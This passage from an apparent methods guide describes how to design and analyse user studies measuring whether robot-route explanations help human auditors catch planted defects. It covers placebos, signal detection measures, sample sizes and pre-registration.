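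Researchers who use simulated readers mostly accept these limits. Kenny and colleagues want their method to complement user testing, and *ConSim* (2025) states that language models do not replace studies with people but can help researchers decide which studies are worth running. For the delivery robot, a designer could ask a language model which route costs less and by how much. If a capable model cannot answer from the text, the text probably lacks the information, and the designer can add it before recruiting anyone. If the model answers correctly, the designer still doesn't know whether an auditor would.

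### How much an ideal reader could gain

Guo and colleagues propose a calculation to do before testing an explanation with people. The designer specifies a decision, a score for each possible result and how often each situation occurs. The designer then calculates the average score an ideal reader would achieve with the available information, and subtracts the average score the same reader would achieve without it. An ideal reader knows all the probabilities and never makes a mistake, so no real reader with the same information can score higher on average.

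Suppose an auditor reviews 100 delivery robots that all faced the same two routes and took route A. The approved price of a collision is $20, but ten robots have it set to $30. The auditor has to flag those ten and knows how common the error is, but not which robots have it. Without explanations, the auditor's best strategy is to pass all 100, which is right in 90 cases.

| What the auditor reads | Most correct verdicts possible | Gain |
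|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90 | – |
| Route A is slower but has fewer expected collisions. | 90 | 0 |
| Route A takes 5 more minutes but has 0.4 fewer expected collisions. | 90 | 0 |
| The same, with the robot's price for a collision | 100 | 10 |

As in the earlier example of a wrong price, the first two explanations do not reveal the error, so a designer can reject them for this task without recruiting participants. The calculation can also show that a task is unsuitable for a study. If only one robot in 1,000 had the wrong price, someone who passed every robot would be right 99.9 per cent of the time, so even a perfect explanation could hardly improve the score. The designer would have to include more faulty robots or give more weight to missed faults.

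The calculation cannot show how many auditors would notice the price. If real auditors caught four of the ten faults and raised no false alarms, they would be right in 94 cases and achieve 40% of the possible gain. If the extra text confused them, they might do worse than with no explanation. Guo and colleagues therefore treat the explanation's effect on people as a separate quantity, which researchers have to measure by giving the explanation to some participants and not others.

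They also prove that an explanation has no value to an ideal reader who already has all the data the program used to produce it, because that reader could work out everything in the explanation unaided. Explanations help auditors who have the full record only because people overlook things, run out of time or don't know what to look for, and no calculation about an ideal reader can measure this. For the same reason, the zeros in the table apply only when the auditor has just the explanation. If the auditor also has the record, even a vague sentence might draw attention to the right row.

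Guo and colleagues applied their method to an earlier experiment in which people judged whether product reviews were positive. The explanations contained very little useful information that people were not already using, and their effect on accuracy ranged from a loss of 2 percentage points to a gain of 1. The researchers say their method would have predicted this, although they did the analysis after the results were known. The analysis also required people's answers without explanations, so it still needed participants.

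The hardest part of doing this calculation in an audit would be supplying the inputs. It needs a set of cases with known right answers, but an organisation may not know how often its agents use a wrong price or an outdated map. Guo and colleagues suggest testing a range of scoring rules when it is unclear how serious each kind of error is, but this does not show how common a fault is.

### Cost, transfer and other readers

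The most common objection to testing with people is that it is slow and expensive, and Moshkovitz and colleagues suspect that this is why machine learning researchers so rarely do it. Payments to members of the public are fairly low. Towers and colleagues paid 100 people £5 each, or £500 in total, for a survey that typically took 14 minutes. Silva and colleagues paid 286 people $5 each, or $1,430. Professional auditors would cost far more. Preparation takes more work, and Silva and colleagues ran several pilot studies with 54 people before the main experiment.

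An organisation does not have to test every explanation, however. The grammar for the two routes produces only a few kinds of sentence, so one study could cover thousands of deliveries. A study of explanations written by a language model covers less, because the model may word the next one differently. This is another reason to restrict the model's wording in an audit.

Results may also fail to transfer to other readers, tasks or agents, a risk researchers often ignore. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023) reviewed user studies and found that 170 of 206 papers gave no reason for their number of participants. Of 117 papers with quantitative results, 94 stated conclusions about people in general, using phrases such as "People prefer", rather than only the participants. *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*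 (2024) adds that researchers adopted user studies without clear guidelines, so their findings are hard to compare and may not apply to real settings.

Suh and colleagues reply that the datasets used to measure AI accuracy are also biased and may not match a system's intended use, but researchers still rely on them. The field does apply a double standard, but that does not make a study of students informative about auditors. The problem is easier to solve for an audit text than for a general method, because the organisation knows who will read the text and what they have to decide, and can test those people on that task.

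Some explanations do not need this kind of test. Suh and colleagues exempt scientific work in which experts can directly check the principles a model has revealed. Moshkovitz and colleagues mainly criticize methods that claim to help users, not research on the inner workings of models. If another program reads the explanation, human comprehension is irrelevant. An engineer who uses an explanation to repair an agent is still a reader, but the best test may be whether the repair works. None of these exceptions covers an explanation that an auditor reads before approving or rejecting a decision.

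## Designing a study that measures whether auditors understand

*Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* describes the closest existing model for a study of auditors. In its experiment, Sukkerd and colleagues asked people to judge a robot's plans against a price list. They recruited 106 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and excluded 7 who failed basic checks. Each of the other 99 received one price list and judged three plans, giving 297 answers. Half the plans in the study were the best available at the participant's prices. The robot had made the other half using different priorities, so they did not fit the price list.

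All participants saw the plan on a map, with its travel time, expected collisions and intrusiveness. Fifty of them also read contrastive explanations that compared the plan with one to three alternatives. Participants then decided whether the plan was the best option and rated their confidence from 0 to 4.

The explanations multiplied the odds of a correct judgment by about 3.8 (a coefficient of 1.34 in the statistical model, since e^1.34 ≈ 3.8). The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 7. The same model implies these results for a typical participant and plan:

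| Plan | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation | Confidence without | Confidence with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best at the participant's prices | 68% | 89% | 2.83 | 3.25 |
| Misaligned | 44% | 75% | 2.82 | 3.24 |

For misaligned plans, the probability of being correct rose from 44 per cent without explanations to 75 per cent with them, which is 1.7 times as high. The paper describes people with explanations as 3.8 times more likely to be correct, but that figure is a ratio of odds, not probabilities.

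Misaligned plans were harder to judge, but people were just as confident about them (p = 0.89). Without explanations, they were wrong about these plans more often than right and did not notice. An auditor in that position would approve faulty decisions and see no need to look further.

This experiment tested whether a comparison with alternatives helps. It cannot show whether numbers work better than words, because both groups saw the plan's figures and the explanations gave each difference first as an amount and then in words. Sukkerd and colleagues also required all participants to calculate the total cost of each plan, so they had to apply the prices. Auditors reading a routine explanation may not do that unprompted.

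### Four texts and a placebo

The missing study can keep the price list and the verdict. Every participant would get the approved standard, which sets prices of $20 a collision, $1 a minute and $0.50 an office and requires a map no more than seven days old, and a button that opens the full decision record. Only the text above the button would differ between groups.

The button that opens the full record makes up for the extra information in a figure. It gives all groups access to the same facts, so the study measures how well each text guides an auditor through them. A time limit, such as two minutes per decision, would stop participants from ignoring the text and reading every record in full. The software should log who opens the record.

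Crossing two kinds of wording with two amounts of content gives four texts:

| | Short | Full |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | The robot took route A instead of route B because route A has 0.4 fewer expected collisions, although it takes 5 more minutes. | The robot took route A instead of route B because route A has 0.4 fewer expected collisions, although it takes 5 more minutes and passes 2 more offices. It counts a collision as $20, a minute as $1 and an office as $0.50. Overall, route A costs $2 less. |
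| Qualitative | The robot took route A instead of route B because route A has fewer expected collisions, although it is slower. | The robot took route A instead of route B because route A has fewer expected collisions, although it is slower and passes more offices. It counts a collision as worse than a minute, and a minute as worse than an office. Overall, route A costs less. |

At either length, the exact text is only three words longer than the qualitative one, so length is unlikely to explain a difference between them. The crossed design can also show whether figures help only when the text includes the prices. Each participant should read only one kind of text, because someone who has already seen the prices will know what to look for in a text that omits them.

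A full text might still do better than a short one simply because a longer text makes people spend more time on the decision. A fifth group should therefore read a placebo of similar length:

> The robot compared routes A and B on travel time, expected collisions and offices passed. It used its price for each of these to work out a total cost for each route, then took route A.

All of this is true, but participants would already know it from the instructions and the robot's choice. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) used similar placebos in a study of 189 people who had to choose the best age to claim a US state pension. In a later test, people who had practised with real explanations were off by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 years after placebos and 2.87 after no explanation. Real explanations were significantly better than placebos, but not significantly better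 than no explanation (p = 0.07). People were equally satisfied with the agent whether its explanations were real or placebos.

The placebo and no-explanation groups performed about equally well, so a study with few participants can reasonably leave out the no-explanation group. It should still include a placebo, which most of the studies reviewed by Pičulin and colleagues left out. A real explanation of a different decision would be a poor substitute for the placebo, because its figures would contradict the record and readers might flag a sound decision for that reason.

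### Planting defects

Each participant could review eight decisions, four sound and four with a planted defect. The table uses the two routes, but the figures should vary between decisions.

| Planted defect | Robot's choice | Where a reader could see it without opening the record |
|---|---|---|
| A collision costs $30 instead of $20 | Route A, which is also cheaper at the approved prices | Exact full text |
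| An office costs $50 instead of $0.50 | Route B, although route A is cheaper at the approved prices | Both full texts, with a clue in the exact short text |
| The map is eight days old | Route A | None of the texts |

In the $50 office case, a reader of the qualitative full text would learn that the robot counts an office as worse than a collision, which contradicts the approved prices. A reader of the exact short text would learn that route B saves 5 minutes but adds 0.4 expected collisions. At the approved prices, the time saved is worth $5 and the added collisions cost $8, so a careful reader would have reason to open the record.

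The mix of defects largely determines which text can perform best. If every defect were a $30 collision price, the exact full text would have an unfair advantage, as the explanation that included the price did in the earlier case of a hidden defect. If every defect were an old map, no text could reveal it. The researchers should report results for each defect separately. If readers of the exact full text catch the $30 price no more often than the other groups, they are probably not using the figures.

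The study should include some sound decisions that look odd. For example, the robot might accept 7 extra minutes to avoid 0.4 expected collisions, which looks wasteful but saves $8 in collisions for $7 in time. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which discusses tests of how well people check AI-assisted work, recommends placing true but surprising statements beside the errors, because if a test counts only caught errors, people can score well by doubting everything.

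Participants who flag a decision should also have to name the fault. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, use the term "right-reason hit" for correctly rejecting a decision and identifying the correct fault. Without this check, someone who flags the decision based on the old map because route A "seems slow" would count as having found the defect.

Real defects are probably much rarer than one in two. Participants who expect many defects may flag more decisions than they would at work, so the study can compare the texts but cannot predict how many defects auditors will catch in practice. All groups should receive the same information about how common the defects are.

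### Why accuracy alone misleads

The main measures are the share of defects caught and the share of sound decisions wrongly flagged, known as false alarms. Suppose two groups each judge 100 defective and 100 sound decisions, with these invented results:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defects caught | 60 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| False alarms | 10 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Correct verdicts | 150 of 200 | 150 of 200 |
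| Accuracy | 75% | 75% |

The two texts lead readers to make different errors, even though they look equally good when judged by accuracy alone. In an audit of 1,000 decisions with 50 defects, readers like those in group 1 would miss 20 defects and raise 95 false alarms, while readers like those in group 2 would miss 5 and raise 380. Accuracy in this audit would be 88.5 per cent for group 1 and 61.5 per cent for group 2. An auditor who approved everything without reading would score 95 per cent.

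Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates the ability to tell defective decisions from sound ones from the willingness to flag them. The ability is called sensitivity (d′) and the willingness is called the criterion (c):

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of defects caught, and F is the share of sound decisions flagged. The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 90 per cent becomes 1.28. Both groups have a d′ of 1.53, so they are equally good at telling defective decisions from sound ones. The value of c is 0.51 for group 1 and −0.51 for group 2, so group 2 flags decisions on weaker evidence.

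A participant who catches all four defects has an H of 100 per cent, for which z is infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number caught and 1 to the number of defects, which gives 4.5 out of 5, or 90 per cent.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found this kind of shift in the judgments of 290 people who had to decide whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Accuracy did not differ significantly between people who worked alone and those who received AI recommendations. But people with recommendations needed less evidence to say that a theme was present, especially if the recommendation came with an explanation. Those who knew more about the task were better at it, but their criterion was no different. The way a text presents a decision may therefore influence experienced auditors too.

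Longer texts could make readers too suspicious. Chen and colleagues had five language models review restaurant recommendations, and varied only the labels on the evidence and the detail in the account of how an assistant had chosen each restaurant. The models caught nearly every planted error at all levels of detail, but in the most affected model, false alarms rose from 58 to 96 per cent as the accounts became more detailed. People may not react this way, but the result is a good reason to count false alarms when comparing short and full texts.

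### Time and confidence

Full texts also take longer to read. An auditor who needs three minutes per decision instead of two will review a third fewer decisions in a day, so some defects will go unseen. The researchers should report the median time, because a few participants who leave the page open can distort the mean.

Auditors' confidence is useful only when considered together with whether their answers are correct. Sukkerd and colleagues scored participants' confidence as positive for a correct answer and negative for a wrong one. For misaligned plans, the score estimated by their model rose from −0.24 without explanations, where confidence in wrong answers outweighed confidence in correct ones, to 1.48 with explanations.

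This score would be a poor basis for bonus payments. Someone who is 60 per cent sure would earn 0.8 points on average by claiming the top confidence of 4, but only 0.2 by claiming 1. Paying a fixed bonus for each correct verdict removes the incentive to overstate confidence and does not reward people for flagging everything.

Self-rated understanding should be a secondary measure at most. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 97 papers with user studies and found that explanations improved how well people felt they understood, but had mixed effects on tests of understanding. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) used language models in place of readers and found a similar gap, with explanations making the models more confident but no more accurate on any of five tasks.

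### How many people the study needs

Suppose readers of one text give the correct verdict 65 per cent of the time and readers of another 80 per cent. The researchers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference, with the usual 5 per cent risk of a false positive. The number of independent judgments each group needs is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.65 × 0.35 + 0.80 × 0.20] / (0.80 − 0.65)² ≈ 135

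where 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent risk and 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance.

Eight judgments from one person are not independent, because a careful reader tends to do well on all of them. If the correlation between one person's judgments is 0.1, the required number of judgments is multiplied by 1 + (8 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.7. Each group then needs 135 × 1.7 ≈ 230 judgments, or about 29 people.

The correlation is a guess until someone runs a pilot study. The results of Sukkerd and colleagues imply a value of roughly 0.07, but their study admitted only people who passed a qualification test. Auditors with different backgrounds could vary more than those participants did.

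| Correlation between one person's judgments | People per group |
|---|---|
| 0.07 | 26 |
| 0.1 | 29 |
| 0.3 | 53 |

These numbers are for accuracy over all eight decisions. If the main measure is the share of defects caught, only the four defective decisions count. Detecting a rise from 65 to 80 per cent then takes about 44 people per group at a correlation of 0.1, or 220 for the five groups. Testing whether figures help more in full texts than in short ones takes about twice as many people per group, even if the extra benefit is as large as 15 percentage points.

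Some recent studies have been smaller. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) tested template-based explanations of robot teams on only 21 people. Each person used both the new method and an older one, in varying order, and people made significantly more correct predictions with the new one. This sample was enough because the difference was very large and comparing people with themselves removes much of the variation. Changing "0.4 fewer" to "fewer" is likely to have a much smaller effect.

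*Explanation Navigator* (2026) reports a calculated sample size of 53 people per group, which assumes a "medium" effect. For an audit, the smallest improvement that would justify changing the text is a better starting point. If that improvement is 10 percentage points, from 70 to 80 per cent, each group needs 62 people even for overall accuracy.

Finding no significant difference between texts does not show that they work equally well. To address this, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, decided in advance that a drop of 10 percentage points in accuracy would matter. Their 200 participants predicted a simulated AI's decisions from charts with highlights that varied in correctness. Participants were 1.9 points less accurate when the highlights were 55 per cent correct than when they were 70 per cent correct, and the data ruled out a drop as large as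 10 points. They were 6.6 points less accurate with highlights that were 85 per cent correct than with fully correct ones, but the true difference could plausibly have been anything from a drop of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7, so the paper rightly called that comparison inconclusive.

### Who should take part

The best participants are the auditors who will read the explanations, but few organisations can recruit 220 of them. With 60 auditors, the researchers could compare the two texts the organisation is considering, and use students or paid online participants to test the other texts. Students are easy to recruit and train, but they have less experience judging whether evidence is good enough. Online participants are useful for finding confusing instructions and defects that are too easy to spot. If the auditors and the online participants rank the same two texts differently, the organisation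 should use the auditors' ranking.

Another problem with online studies is that participants may now ask a chatbot for the answer. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed 250 people in mid-2025. They suspected that under 10 per cent of participants on Prolific, a recruitment website popular with researchers, had used a language model to write answers, compared with over 80 per cent on Mechanical Turk. They looked only at written answers, but participants could also have a chatbot compare the robot's prices with the approved list, in which case the study would measure the chatbot's comprehension instead of theirs.

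Ordinary attention checks, such as "select 'disagree' for this question", no longer reliably catch participants who answer with language models, because the models can pass them. Xu and Malkin recommend recording keystrokes and pasted text, and giving explicit instructions about AI use. On Prolific, they suspected no AI use among participants they had asked to avoid it. On Mechanical Turk, disabling copy and paste made the data worse. For a study of auditors, supervised sessions are safer if the organisation can arrange them.

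### Preparing participants and fixing the plan

All groups need the same training. It should explain that 0.4 expected collisions means an average of 40 in 100 trips, show how to apply the price list, and include a few practice decisions with feedback. It should not include the defects that will appear in the test, because participants would otherwise look for a known fault instead of relying on the text.

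Baer and colleagues checked that people understood the instructions before assigning them to groups, and turned away those who failed twice. The order matters because excluding people after they have read the texts can make a confusing text look better than it is, as may have happened in Wang and colleagues' scout-robot study. Anyone who fails a later attention check should stay in the main analysis, and a second analysis should test whether excluding them changes the result.

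Before collecting data, the researchers should pre-register the study by publishing a dated plan that names the main measure, the main comparison, the number of participants and the rules for exclusion. With five texts, three defects and several measures, they could easily run 20 tests. If the texts made no difference and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one "significant" result would still be 64 per cent.

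An ethics board should also review the plan. Auditors could suffer professionally if their employer saw their individual scores, so the researchers should keep those scores confidential. Researchers need to tell participants in advance that some decisions contain faults and that the software records their keystrokes. Afterwards, they should tell participants which decisions were faulty. Xu and Malkin paid everyone, including people they suspected of using a chatbot, which is fair because such suspicions can be wrong.

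### Analysing the answers

The analysis has to allow for differences between people and between decisions. A mixed-effects model does both. For the four real texts, it could be

log odds of flagging = β₀ + β₁ · exact + β₂ · full + β₃ · exact · full + person + decision

where "exact" is 1 for texts with figures and 0 for the others, and "full" is 1 for full texts and 0 for short ones. β₁ is then the effect of figures in a short text, and β₃ is how much more they help in a full one. The "person" term allows for some participants flagging more than others, and the "decision" term for some decisions being easier to judge. The researchers fit the model once to the defective decisions, to compare defects caught, and once to the sound ones, to compare false alarms. A separate model can compare each text with the placebo.

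Without the person term, the analysis would treat 232 answers from 29 people as independent. If answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.1, the 232 answers carry about as much information as 136 independent ones. The study should also account for differences between decisions. In the experiment by Sukkerd and colleagues, differences between questions accounted for slightly more variation than differences between people. Their experiment used 48 questions, and a study of the two-route texts should likewise draw each participant's eight decisions from a larger pool.

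### Signs that something went wrong

Many faults in a study leave a recognisable pattern in its results.

| Pattern in the results | Likely fault | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Every group catches nearly all the defects | Defects are too obvious | Plant subtler ones |
| Every group does little better than guessing | Participants did not understand the task | Improve the training |
| Defects caught and false alarms rise together | The text makes people more suspicious, not better at judging | Report d′ and c |
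| The placebo does as well as the full texts | Extra reading time or the record explains the benefit | Check reading times and who opened the record |
| People flag defective decisions but name the wrong fault | Lucky guesses | Count only right-reason hits |
| One group loses many more people than the others | The text drove some readers away | Include everyone who was assigned to a text |
| Written answers are long, polished and pasted in | Chatbot use | Use supervised sessions |
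| The effect disappears when one decision is left out | That decision was unusual | Use a larger pool of decisions |
| The plausible range includes both no effect and a large one | Too few participants | Call the result inconclusive and recruit more in a new study |

An average score can also hide the fact that a text works for some auditors and fails for others. In Baer and colleagues' study, participants given fully correct highlights averaged 69 per cent, but many scored either very high or close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Researchers should therefore plot each auditor's score before comparing groups.

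A pilot with about ten people per group will usually reveal defects that are too easy to find and instructions that nobody understands. It is too small to show which text is better. Its participants should not take part in the main study, because they have already seen the defects.
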